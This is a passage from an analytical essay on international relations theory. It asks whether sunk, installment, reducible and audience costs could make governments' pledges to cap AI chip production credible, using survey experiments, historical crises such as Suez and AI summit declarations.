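An American nuclear base in an allied country involves two kinds of costly signal. The construction money is a sunk cost, and the yearly expense of guarding and staffing the base is an installment cost. A receiver may discount installment costs because they lie in the future and because the sender might stop paying. A government that has promised ten years of funding can cut the budget in the third year, unless something else ties its hands.

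Quek used reducible costs to explain why some fairly cheap gestures seem to impress opponents. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, President Kennedy announced that the United States had evacuated the families of its personnel at Guantánamo Bay, its naval base in Cuba. Like a bomb shelter, the evacuation did little to help win a war but would have reduced the losses from one, so it was worth more to a government prepared to fight than to one that was bluffing.

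A government could similarly prepare for a chip cap, for instance by building a system to record what each factory produces. It would need the system anyway if the cap came into force, while a government that intended to stay out would have wasted most of the money. In the supplement to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek explains that the sender of a military threat recovers a reducible cost only if the other side presents a challenge and the sender then fights. By the same logic, a government that prepared for a cap would lose its investment if no treaty followed. Even a willing government may hold back if it considers a treaty unlikely, so a lack of preparation is only weak evidence of unwillingness.

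### Quek's experiments

On 5 and 6 December 2017, Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Every participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each participant to one kind of cost and one amount (0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly"). In the reducible version, for example, X had already incurred the cost and would recover it if it carried out the threat. Participants then judged how likely X was to carry out its threat, and Quek scored their answers from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

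| Kind of cost | Average score at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk, tied-hands and reducible costs made the threat significantly more credible than a cost of zero. For installment costs, the increase from 4.00 to 4.35 was not statistically significant (p = 0.147), although the high cost scored somewhat better than the low one. A low cost added credibility only when it was reducible. For the other three kinds, a cost of 2 scored slightly lower than zero, but not significantly so. Quek suggests that a sender who could have paid 10 and chose to pay 2 may look half-hearted.

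The experiments support the claim that a small reducible cost is better than none, but they do not show that it is more convincing than a small tied-hands cost, such as a public pledge that would be mildly embarrassing to break. A cost of zero means the same thing in all four versions, yet the average scores at zero ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording must have had a considerable effect. The reducible version scored lowest at zero. At a cost of 2 it scored 4.04, no better than the tied-hands version at 4.18, and at a cost of 10 the two were almost equal.

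The evidence also comes from ordinary Americans judging an abstract threat of war, which is very different from officials judging a promise about industrial policy. The difference in audience is less of a concern because Quek cites earlier work in which a sample of very senior elites responded to costly signals much as a national sample did. That work doesn't address the difference between a threat and a promise of restraint.

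### Senders and receivers read signals differently

In those experiments, participants only judged a signal that someone else had supposedly sent. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, had people play both roles in games with real incentives, run online and in a laboratory at MIT. He randomly assigned senders high or low resolve and let them choose whether to pay a sunk cost. Senders with high resolve were more likely to pay, so paying indicated resolve, but receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid.

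Threats that had cost nothing also deterred 51 percent of receivers online and 56 percent in the laboratory. The sunk cost in these games was only 2 on the ten-point scale, so receivers might have responded more to a larger one, as they did in the 2017 experiments.

If governments behave like these players, a state that is willing to accept limits might take a costly step without gaining trust, while another government might gain some with a speech. A receiver would be safer working out which governments would have taken the costly step than relying on how sincere the act seems.

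### What different AI policies reveal

Governments that sign declarations on AI also take other, costlier steps. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied the four kinds of cost to such policies in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They class public commitments and votes in international bodies as tying hands, and licensing requirements and investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. They count long-term verification of AI systems as an installment cost, along with tools for tracking the use of AI chips. Their examples of reducible costs include investments in more interpretable AI models.

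Under this scheme, a summit signature is a tied-hands signal, and its strength depends on whether anyone would punish a government for ignoring it. The table lists five other acts, the main kind of cost each carries, and how a state unwilling to accept a chip cap would probably behave.

| Act | Main kind of cost | Would an unwilling state also do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting a summit | Sunk | Yes, for the prestige |
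| Funding an AI safety institute | Sunk to set up, installment to run | Often, since testing models is useful without a cap |
| Passing a law to license chip production | Partly installment, partly reducible | Less often, unless it wanted the law for another purpose |
| Admitting inspectors to chip factories | Installment, and it also makes a penalty more likely | Rarely, if the inspectors could detect cheating |
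| Posting a forfeitable deposit | Reducible | Yes, if cheating was worth more than the deposit |

Hosting a summit takes money and a great deal of diplomatic effort, but the host spends both regardless of what it later decides about chips. It also gains attention and influence over the declaration's text. An unwilling government would enjoy these benefits as much as a willing one, so Spence's condition fails. The same objection applies, though less strongly, to funding a safety institute. The funding shows that a government takes some AI risks seriously, but a government can want to know which models are dangerous and still want its factories to sell as many chips as possible. A later government can also stop the funding.

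A domestic law on chip production is a more relevant example. A cap would require such a law anyway, so a willing government that passed it early would only be taking a necessary step sooner. But governments may want the same powers for other reasons, such as enforcing export controls. A law that only requires factories to report their output is consistent with any policy. If the law also let the government refuse a license because total output is too high, it would be difficult to explain except as preparation for a limit.

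Inspections come closest to Spence's example. All chipmaking countries would worry about their firms' trade secrets, but only a country that intended to cheat would also have to worry about being caught. An unwilling state therefore has more to lose by accepting inspections. Inspections also raise the expected penalty for reneging, because others can punish only the breaches they discover.

There is some evidence that intrusive arrangements can work this way. Martin and Page Fortna studied 64 cases from civil wars between 1989 and 1997, modeling a government's consent to peacekeepers as a costly signal that it would keep to a peace deal. Peacekeepers are usually too lightly armed to force either side to comply, but a government that admits them gives up some sovereignty. As the model predicted, the parties were more likely to choose peacekeeping over continued fighting where peace was probably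 worth more to them, which the researchers measured roughly by the length of the war. The evidence was weaker on why some parties made peace without peacekeepers. The study supports the model's account of when governments accept peacekeepers, but it does not directly show that their consent convinces the rebels.

A large enough deposit, by contrast, makes the cap credible without revealing which states were willing at the start. Using Martin's numbers, suppose that a state that reneges loses its deposit and faces no other penalty. With a deposit of 5, an unreliable state would still join, renege for 10 and forfeit the 5, for a net gain of 5. Both types would post the deposit, so posting it would reveal nothing. With a deposit of 8, reneging would bring only 2, less than the 3 that the unreliable state gets by cooperating, so both types would post the deposit and cooperate.

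### When power shifts

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use the same four kinds of cost to study a more extreme problem. They imagine that the United States is about to develop AI that would let it dominate its rivals, and ask how it could convince them that it would not threaten their survival. Without that reassurance, a rival might start a war to prevent the AI from being developed. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will necessarily confer so much power, but argue that rivals might act on the fear that it will.

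They describe a "power shift" problem, in which a penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger. They also argue that sunk and installment costs could not reassure a rival at all. An aggressive United States would have even more to gain from avoiding an early war than a restrained one, since it would survive to dominate the others. It would therefore accept any such cost that a restrained United States would accept, wait until it had the advantage and then exploit it.

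This conclusion seems to conflict with Martin's model, in which an entry cost between 5 and 8 separates the types perfectly. The two differ in which state benefits more from being trusted. Martin's penalty reduces the unreliable state's benefit to 5, below the reliable state's 8. In Patell and Guest's scenario, the aggressive state faces no comparable penalty, so trust is worth more to it than to the restrained one. Whether a sunk cost would be informative in talks on chips therefore depends on whether the agreement also punishes cheating effectively.

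Much of their scenario does not apply to a chip cap. Cheating on a cap would threaten a rival's market share or its relative position in AI, but probably not its immediate survival. A chipmaking country would also remain easier to punish, because it depends on foreign machines, memory, materials and customers. A state that could dominate the world, by contrast, would have much less reason to care about its trading partners.

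The general point about growing stakes still applies, because if AI chips became more valuable over the life of the agreement, states would gain more by cheating. Suppose the value of reneging in Martin's example rose from 10 to 14 while the penalty stayed at 5. Reneging would then yield 9, more than the 8 the reliable state gets by cooperating, so even that state would break its word. The parties could guard against this by tying the penalty to the value of the chips a state produced beyond its share.

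Patell and Guest suggest a forfeitable deposit, or escrow, as one way to make a promise of restraint credible, though they consider it speculative and far outside what governments would accept today. They identify three difficulties:

- If the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, an unwilling state can simply wait until then before it reneges.
- A deposit large enough to deter cheating may be too large for politicians to approve.
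- A very powerful state might take the deposit back by force.

One proposal for avoiding the problem of timing is for the United States to keep some of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. It would never need to ask for their return, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. A party to a chip cap could do the same if its own firms and agencies had a use for the computing power. Seizure by force is a smaller worry here because most of the countries whose consent matters are not military superpowers.

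### When governments change

The other problem Patell and Guest describe, "type shift", applies almost unchanged to a chip cap. Most signaling models treat a state's type as fixed, although an election can change it. In their model, a rival refrains from war only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from being dominated. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, the rival can tolerate at most a 10 percent chance that a restrained government turns aggressive.

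Governments negotiating a cap could tolerate more risk that a partner is unreliable, because less is at stake. In the earlier example, state B stood to gain 5 or lose 5, so it could cooperate as long as A had at least a 50 percent chance of being reliable. But a cap would have to last for many years. Suppose A is certainly willing when it joins, and each election brings a 20 percent chance that an unwilling government permanently replaces a willing one. The chance that A is still willing after three elections is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. After four elections it falls to 41 percent, which is too low for B to keep cooperating.

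Patell and Guest suggest that regular diplomacy can help, because each new assurance is evidence about the current government. AI summits partly serve this purpose, since each new text gives the current government an occasion to state its position. But a new assurance that costs nothing is still cheap talk, and it can reveal a change in policy but not prevent one.

Costs that outlast an election offer more protection. A new government could repeal a licensing law or expel inspectors, but other parties would notice and could respond before it produced many extra chips. If the previous government had left a deposit abroad, the new one would lose it by breaking the cap, even if it had never supported the agreement.

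## Audience costs: who would punish a government for breaking a summit pledge

Because no court enforces a summit declaration, it can constrain a government only through audience costs, the penalties that voters, parliaments or other states impose on a government that breaks a public pledge.

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a contest in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs audience costs, which grow as the public confrontation continues. Staying in the contest therefore shows the opponent a growing readiness to fight. Fearon expected democratic leaders to face stronger domestic audiences, which would make them less likely to back down and better able to signal their intentions.

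Not every loss of support after a retreat is an audience cost. A leader who gives way loses something simply because the other side gets what it wants. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, emphasize that Fearon counted this loss separately, since a leader would suffer it without having threatened anything. The audience cost is only the extra penalty for breaking a pledge:

audience cost = approval without a pledge − approval after a broken pledge, with the same outcome in both cases

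Suppose 50 percent of South Koreans would approve of a government that never promised to limit chip output and did not limit it. If only 44 percent would approve of a government that promised a limit and then did not impose one, the audience cost is 6 percentage points. Voters who would oppose unlimited output with or without a promise lower both figures equally, so they add nothing to the audience cost.

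### Four conditions for punishment at home

Voters will punish a government for breaking a pledge only if they notice the pledge, can tell that the government broke it, disapprove, and have some means of punishing it.

Whether voters notice a broken pledge depends on how leaders communicate with the public. *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* (Potter and Baum, 2010) treats this communication as central to audience costs. Since parliaments usually have no vote on a declaration, journalists often have no domestic debate to cover. The host country is a partial exception, as British voters were probably more likely to hear about the Bletchley declaration than Dutch or Japanese voters.

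The second condition is harder to meet, especially when a text uses qualifiers such as "as appropriate". The Seoul ministers made a clearer promise to work on risk thresholds and have not kept it, but even that promise was too technical for most voters to follow.

It is also doubtful that the public would disapprove, especially if the pledge was to limit chip output. Ignoring such a pledge would bring the country orders, jobs and tax revenue, and people who live near a large chip factory might be relieved.

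Voters in a democracy can punish a government at elections, and senior officials in some authoritarian states can remove a leader. But the government that signed a pledge may be out of office before anyone breaks it. Rishi Sunak's government lost power eight months after the Bletchley summit, so British voters could not punish it for anything its successor did about AI.

A penalty restrains a government only if the government expects it. There is some evidence that politicians fear the public on questions of war. *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies* describes an experiment in which members of the Israeli parliament considered a crisis and were given randomly varied information about public opinion. They were more willing to use force when the public favored it, and they believed that defying the public would do them serious political damage.

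Politicians can misjudge what the public wants. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys from 2004 to 2024 of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public. The elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was and underestimated how much it responds to cues from international organizations. A government might therefore break an international pledge because it wrongly expects voters not to care.

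All four conditions have to hold, so their chances multiply. In a hypothetical case, voters have a 10 percent chance of noticing a pledge. If they notice it, they have a 20 percent chance of being able to tell that the government broke it. If they can tell, there is a 50 percent chance that they disapprove, and then an 80 percent chance that they can punish the government. The chance of punishment is:

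0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent

If punishment meant losing 10 points of support, the government would expect to lose only 0.08 points. Even a summit host's goodwill might be worth more than that.

### What survey experiments measured

The best-known evidence that voters punish empty threats comes from Michael Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). He asked American adults to imagine that one country had invaded another. In one version the president stayed out, and in another the president threatened to use force but did nothing when the invasion continued. The invader succeeded in both versions, so any difference in opinion should reflect the broken threat. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat than after staying out. Asked why they disapproved, respondents tended to mention the president's inconsistency, damaged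 credibility and general incompetence.

Partisan loyalty does not necessarily protect a leader from this reaction. Evers and colleagues (2019) found in *Is There a Trump Effect?* that Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Donald Trump.

Later experiments questioned how much of the effect comes from inconsistency. A president who makes an empty threat, unlike one who stays out, has both threatened force and backed down, and some respondents may dislike the threat itself. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, called this a "belligerence cost" and designed an experiment to separate it from the penalty for inconsistency. Their results suggested that traditional experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency. The relative size of the two penalties also varied considerably with the leader's constituency.

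In *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, Nomikos and Sambanis (2019) identified a third component: voters may think a leader incompetent for failing to achieve the outcome they wanted. They found that this "incompetence cost" was larger than the costs of inconsistency and belligerence. They also argued that the earlier estimates were biased, because reading about a threat changed what respondents believed would probably happen next.

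These findings imply that Tomz's figure would overstate the audience cost of breaking an AI pledge. A promise of restraint threatens nobody, so the belligerence cost would largely disappear. Incompetence would matter if the breach ended badly, for instance if an ally retaliated or an AI system caused a disaster the pledge was meant to prevent. If the breach brought in a new chip factory, many voters would think the government had done well, and the remaining cost would come mainly from the public's dislike of inconsistency.

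Foreign officials would also have to believe that public statements bind the speaker. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, tested this on politicians from the Knesset, Israel's parliament, who resemble the people who make such judgments much more than ordinary survey respondents do. Both tied-hands and sunk-cost signals affected how resolved the politicians and the Israeli public thought another country was. But the politicians differed significantly in how credible they found the signals, and their general views on foreign policy explained these differences better than their military or political experience did.

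The Knesset experiment concerned resolve in a conflict, so it does not show that politicians would believe a promise to limit an industry. Governments also usually make such judgments in groups. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, 2025) found that groups initially rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did and then changed their minds less when given new information. If officials judge AI policy the same way, a ministry that already doubts a country's willingness to accept limits is unlikely to change its view because that country signs a declaration.

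### Suez and the search for audience costs in real crises

In survey experiments, researchers tell respondents plainly that a leader made a threat and failed to carry it out. Snyder and Borghard doubted that news coverage of a real crisis would make this so obvious. They looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any.

Their clearest case is the Suez crisis of 1956. Egypt had nationalized the canal in July, and Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October under a secret plan with Britain and France. Britain and France then gave Israel and Egypt 12 hours to withdraw ten miles from the canal, and demanded that Egypt let their forces occupy positions along it. When Egypt refused, Britain and France bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, but stopped after the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars.

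British voters did not punish Prime Minister Anthony Eden for retreating from Suez in 1956, though few leaders have made such a clear threat and followed it through so weakly. In September, 49 percent opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum and 34 percent supported it. After the ceasefire, 53 percent approved of how Eden had handled the crisis. In December, 53 percent thought it had been right to accept the ceasefire and 34 percent thought the fighting should have continued. Eden resigned in January 1957 for health reasons, and his party increased its majority at the next election. His critics mostly attacked him for using force and for lying to Parliament about the plan with Israel.

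President Jimmy Carter lost support during the Iran hostage crisis, which began in November 1979. But 58 percent of Americans already wanted stronger action in January 1980, before Carter threatened in April to use force to free the hostages. Snyder and Borghard concluded that voters punished Carter for a policy they considered weak and incompetent. Voters would probably have done so even if he had made no threat.

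The two cases support the main argument of *The Cost of Empty Threats*, that voters care more about what a policy achieves than about whether a leader's words and deeds match. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. They add three other reasons why audience costs are rare:

- Leaders avoid threats that would commit them completely, and leave themselves loopholes.
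- Voters care about national honor whether or not their leader has threatened anyone.
- The authoritarian governments that receive threats do not think about democratic politics in the way the theory assumes. President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt, for example, took heart from a huge antiwar rally in London. Eden's accountability to voters made the ultimatum less credible.

In *Audience Costs* (2012), a study of about a dozen crises between great powers, the historian Marc Trachtenberg similarly found little evidence that audience costs had played a crucial role in any of them.

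Defenders of the theory reply that the historical record should rarely contain broken threats for voters to punish, because leaders who fear audience costs will make only the threats they expect to carry out or to succeed with. Snyder and Borghard accept that this makes the evidence harder to interpret, but answer that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that the consequences are then visible. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, tried to avoid the problem by fitting a model of escalation to the record of disputes between states and estimating the cost of backing down from the choices states made. This approach does not require a leader to have been caught bluffing, but the accuracy of its estimates depends on whether states behave as the model assumes.

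By the defenders' reasoning, if governments expected voters to punish them for breaking a summit declaration, those that did not intend to keep it would hesitate to sign. Yet nearly every government invited to endorse the New Delhi declaration seems to have done so. Either most of them intended to do the little it called for, or few expected voters to punish them for ignoring it.

Loopholes are as common in declarations as in threats. In the 1950s the United States reserved the right to respond to aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing", which let it decide later what the threat had meant. The government of a chipmaking country could similarly say that new processors fell outside the definition in a pledge, or that circumstances had changed. Snyder and Borghard cite an experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which audience costs shrank dramatically when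 the president could point to new information. AI changes so quickly that a government could usually find new information to cite.

### Broken promises of restraint

Nearly all of this work concerns threats, and Snyder and Borghard deliberately left promises aside. A promise to limit chip output is more like a promise to stay out of a war than like a threat, because in both promises the government says it will hold back.

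In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) had Americans read about a president who either threatened to enter a conflict and then stayed out, or promised to stay out and then entered. Both presidents lost support, but the one who broke the promise lost less. Kai Quek also found a penalty for breaking a promise of peace in a 2017 experiment with a similar design. Makito Takei and Phil Paolino repeated the experiment by Levy and colleagues in 2023 but found no penalty for breaking the promise. In *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, Takei (2025) therefore describes the evidence on domestic punishment as mixed.

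Trade offers a closer parallel to a chip cap, because a trade agreement also limits what a government may do for its own industries. Stephen Chaudoin's *Promises or Policies?* (2014) used a survey experiment to test whether Americans object when a president breaks a trade agreement. People without strong views on trade disapproved of the breach. People with strong views reacted mainly to the trade policy itself, whether or not it broke an agreement. This is discouraging for a chip cap, because the workers, investors and local politicians who depend on chip factories would follow the issue most closely and have strong views about it. A broken promise would mainly bother people without strong views, who would be the least likely to hear of it.

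Partisanship can make the problem worse. *The Price of Peace* (2020), by Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun, examines American views of the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. It uses two survey experiments to test whether costly concessions by Iran reassured people. The concessions mostly reassured those who were already least wary of Iran. People who distrusted Iran tended to dismiss them, so information that should have brought the two groups closer together pushed them further apart.

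Audience costs can be weaker when a country's parties disagree about a commitment. The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 under Donald Trump, who had campaigned against it, and for many of his supporters the withdrawal fulfilled a promise. Similarly, if one party in a chipmaking country adopted a cap and the other ran against it, the second party could expect its own voters to reward it for breaking the country's word.

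### Foreign audiences

Other governments have different reasons from voters to punish a broken pledge, and they can do so even when voters at home approve of the breach. They may trust the country less, withdraw cooperation they had offered in return for the pledge, or impose a new penalty.

Takei's experiment measured the first of these, loss of reputation. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a massive military buildup in the 2030s, by China for half of them and by Japan for the other half. Some respondents in each group also read that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment, to a "peaceful rise" for China and to military restraint for Japan. All respondents then rated how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments, on a scale from 1 to 4.

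Learning of the broken commitment lowered China's credibility by 0.40 points and the share of people likely to believe it by 18 percentage points. Japan's average credibility fell by only 0.16 points, from 3.07 to 2.91, and the drop of 5 percentage points in the share likely to believe it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). The difference between the two countries was significant.

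This is some of the best evidence that breaking even a loosely worded commitment can hurt a state. A "peaceful rise" is at least as vague as most of the Bletchley text, and the respondents were outside observers of the dispute. But Takei told them directly about the breach, which removed two of the four obstacles that a summit pledge faces. The damage was also limited. For each country, Takei asked about support for the policy change, willingness to work with the government, trust in the government and trust in the country's citizens. Only three of the eight results showed a significant loss, and respondents still wanted to cooperate with both countries on shared concerns.

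The smaller penalty for Japan matters for a chip cap because South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan all have close ties to the United States. Takei suggests that people excuse an ally's conduct as a response to circumstances but blame a rival's on its character. Americans might also have welcomed a stronger Japan. Under either explanation, Americans would probably be lenient if a friendly country made more chips than it had promised, especially if American firms bought them, but much less lenient if China did the same. Chinese observers might well be harsher on America's friends than on China for the same breaches.

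Reciprocity, the second kind of foreign punishment, works only if other states gave something in exchange for the promise. Under a binding cap they would have done so, and if the Netherlands sold machines to a factory that broke the limit, the other parties could stop meeting their own obligations. The summit declarations contain no such exchange. The United States did not limit anything at New Delhi in return for South Korea's signature, so it would have nothing to take back if South Korea ignored the text.

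The third kind, retaliation, goes beyond ending cooperation. Governments could impose tariffs, refuse to license exports or shut a country out of joint projects. These measures could hurt a chipmaking country badly, but they would also hurt the countries that imposed them. A government that cut off TSMC would lose its own supply of processors. Governments have accepted such losses to keep advanced chips from rivals, but they are unlikely to do so over a non-binding text that does not define a breach.

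Patell and Guest add that states usually hold one another to account through repeated dealings. The members of a chip cap would meet often and need one another's goods for years, so breaking a binding promise could seriously hurt the member that broke it. A government that broke a summit declaration would probably face only some embarrassment at the next summit, and the host might not raise the matter.

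### When audience costs are too small

Weak audience costs may be worse than none. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) studies a state that wants to deter a challenger from taking something it holds, such as an island. Only the state knows whether it would fight. By threatening publicly, it creates an audience cost for backing down.

An invented example shows why the size of this cost matters. Suppose a defender values keeping an island at 10 and losing it at 0. A defender that lacks resolve would get −4 from fighting, so it would rather give the island up. Suppose also that a threat, if believed, deters half of all challengers.

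With an audience cost of 1, a bluff is equally likely to bring 10 or −1, an average of 4.5. Unresolved defenders therefore make the same threat as resolved ones, and challengers have reason to doubt it. With an audience cost of 5, backing down would be worse than fighting, so even an unresolved defender that made the threat would carry it out, and challengers can believe it.

A large audience cost can also work by stopping unresolved defenders from bluffing. If threats deterred only one challenger in five, an audience cost of 3 would make a bluff worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4, so only resolved defenders would make threats.

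Sawada and colleagues show that when the largest feasible audience cost is too small, unresolved states sometimes or always copy resolved ones. The challenger cannot tell them apart, so it sometimes attacks a resolved state that it suspects of bluffing, and the two go to war. War is more frequent than when states signal with sunk costs. A somewhat higher maximum audience cost does not always help, because it can lower the defender's payoff.

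Their remedy is for the state to commit in advance to a rule for how it will signal. Before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute, the state passes a law or sets up an automated system that will translate its resolve into visible actions, while leaving it free to fight or give way. Because the rule prevents an unresolved state from copying a resolved one, the actions only have to be distinguishable, so the state can use the least costly ones. If high resolve is likely enough, the best rule reverses the usual meaning of a costly signal, so that the unresolved state takes the costly action and the resolved one does nothing. The closest existing examples are systems such as DEFCON, the American scale of military readiness, which links levels of threat to costly preparations that an adversary can observe.

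Summit declarations resemble the case with small audience costs. Willing and unwilling governments sign the same text, and a government that takes every signature seriously will sometimes cut its own output for a partner that never intended to follow. A parliament could adapt the remedy by requiring an independent office to assess every year whether the country was ready to join a chip cap and publish its answer. A later government would have less control over what other states learned about its intentions, though it could still refuse to join. The assessment would not stop a member from cheating, so a cap would still need a penalty.

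### What would make an AI pledge costlier to break

Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, found that vague threats carry lower audience costs than specific ones. The same should hold for promises, because a vague promise gives an audience less to hold against the government. A pledge to "promote responsible growth in computing capacity" could survive almost any policy. A government would find it much harder to explain away a pledge such as this invented one:

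*By 31 December 2029, factories in our territory will produce no more than a stated amount of AI computing power a year. The minister for industry will report the total to parliament every March, and the national audit office will publish a review of the figures.*

Each part makes a different excuse harder. Once the date has passed, the government can't excuse inaction by saying that it still intends to act. The number, with a definition of which chips count, lets outsiders compare the promise with the result. A named minister gives journalists and opposition politicians someone to question, and the yearly report gives them an occasion to do so. With the published review, they don't have to rely on the government's own account or understand chip production themselves.

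In the earlier hypothetical case, the government expected to lose 0.08 points of support by breaking its pledge. If adding a date and a number to the pledge raised the chance that voters could recognize a breach from 20 to 90 percent, the expected loss would rise to 0.36 points. If the minister's report and the review also raised the chance that voters noticed the pledge from 10 to 50 percent, the loss would reach 1.8 points. That is more than 20 times the original figure, but still small compared with what a large chip industry might be worth to a government at election time.

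None of these additions would make voters disapprove of a breach that benefits them. Support from the main opposition party might help more. Snyder and Borghard cite Kenneth Schultz's finding that democratic leaders generally avoid irrevocable threats unless the opposition agrees with the policy, and that the opposition's support makes a threat more credible. If both main parties in a chipmaking country endorsed the same limit, neither could easily campaign on breaking it, and the pledge would be more likely to survive a change of government.

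A more exact pledge would also attract fewer signatures. Governments that prefer flexibility would ask to remove the number or would stay away, though some of them might accept a different limit. A host that measures success by how many governments sign therefore has a reason to leave the number out.

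## Why states choose non-binding texts, and what the choice reveals

To learn anything from the kind of text a government signs, observers have to distinguish whether it is binding, precise and deep. A text is binding if international law governs it, precise if outsiders can tell whether a state has kept to it, and deep to the extent that it requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. These properties need not occur together. For example, a government can put an exact number into a pledge that has no legal force, or sign a treaty that obliges it to do almost nothing.

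Scholars often use the term "soft law" without distinguishing these properties. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, describe a scheme by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal in which law is softer if it is less binding, less precise, or less subject to rulings by a third party such as a court. Here, soft law means only non-binding texts that set out expected conduct. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), point out that a non-binding agreement can still be precise or vague, and deep or shallow.

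Suppose a country's factories would produce 100 units of AI computing power next year without an agreement. A treaty limit of 120 units would be binding and precise but would have no depth, because the country would stay below it anyway. A limit of 80 would have a depth of 20, and so would a non-binding pledge to stay below 80. Depth can also change over time. If output without an agreement would grow to 200 units within a few years, the limit of 120 would then have a depth of 80.

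The table places one agreement in each combination of form and depth.

| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binding | The New Delhi declaration on AI, which contains no concrete commitments | The North Sea declarations, in which governments pledged to roughly halve some kinds of pollution |
| Binding | The Council of Europe's AI convention | The Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer |

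The New Delhi declaration is neither binding nor deep, and a chip cap would be both. The reason the declaration was non-binding partly determines whether a government that signed it might also accept a cap.

The host and the most reluctant of the governments it wants to include largely decide whether a declaration is binding, and the other governments can only accept or reject the text. South Korea, for example, could not have signed a binding Bletchley declaration, because nobody offered one. Non-binding texts were also normal in AI policy before the summits began. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) lists among them a 2019 recommendation by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and a 2021 recommendation that 193 countries adopted through UNESCO, the UN's cultural organization.

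### Speed, secrecy and uncertainty

Charles Lipson argued in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) that governments avoid treaties when they need to act quickly, want to keep a bargain quiet or expect to change its terms. The deal that ended the Cuban missile crisis was hurried, and it included President Kennedy's secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Speed is a more plausible reason than secrecy for making the summit declarations non-binding, because a host wants a text by the end of a two-day meeting. Secrecy cannot explain the choice, since hosts publicize the declarations as widely as they can. If speed was the reason, the non-binding form is not evidence of whether the signatories were willing to be bound, since a treaty would have taken too long either way. But speed explains the Bletchley declaration better than the New Delhi one, because governments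 had more than two years between the two to begin negotiating a treaty, and none of the four declarations calls for such talks.

Abbott and Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), emphasized uncertainty and the effort of reaching agreement. Governments bargain harder over a binding text, have lawyers examine every clause, and must then get it ratified. If they don't yet know how a technology will develop, they may prefer to learn from a non-binding text before committing themselves. Hathaway's slides for the Council of Europe, *Nonbinding International Agreements*, similarly suggest that such agreements may suit fast-moving technology.

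Uncertainty is the most encouraging explanation for anyone who hopes for a treaty, because it implies that some signatories would go further once they knew more. It also implies that the texts should become firmer as governments learn. Instead they became weaker, moving from a warning of "catastrophic" harm at Bletchley to praise for voluntary measures at New Delhi. This is evidence against the explanation, but not decisive evidence, because AI has advanced so fast that governments may be as uncertain now as they were in 2023.

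Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, propose a related reason, which they call delegation. States that doubt the current rules will keep suiting them may want to let a leading state depart from a rule and others follow, without formal renegotiation. The definition of an AI chip in a production agreement would probably need this kind of updating. However, Guzman and Meyer accept that a lower penalty for departing from a rule also encourages states that only want to exploit their partners. Either type of government could therefore prefer flexibility.

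### Trading legal force for substance

In *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005), Kal Raustiala argued that states trade off an agreement's legal form against its depth and its arrangements for monitoring and enforcement. A government that has to accept a binding text will often insist on weaker obligations, but it may promise more if the text is non-binding.

By this reasoning, an ambitious non-binding text is fairly good news, because its signatories wanted or at least tolerated the substance and worried mainly about legal risk. The New Delhi signatories gave up legal force without getting deeper commitments in return. This suggests that legal risk was not the main obstacle, and that making the text binding would not have been enough to constrain its signatories. At least some of the governments whose support the host wanted probably objected to the substance as well.

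### Limiting the losses from a breach

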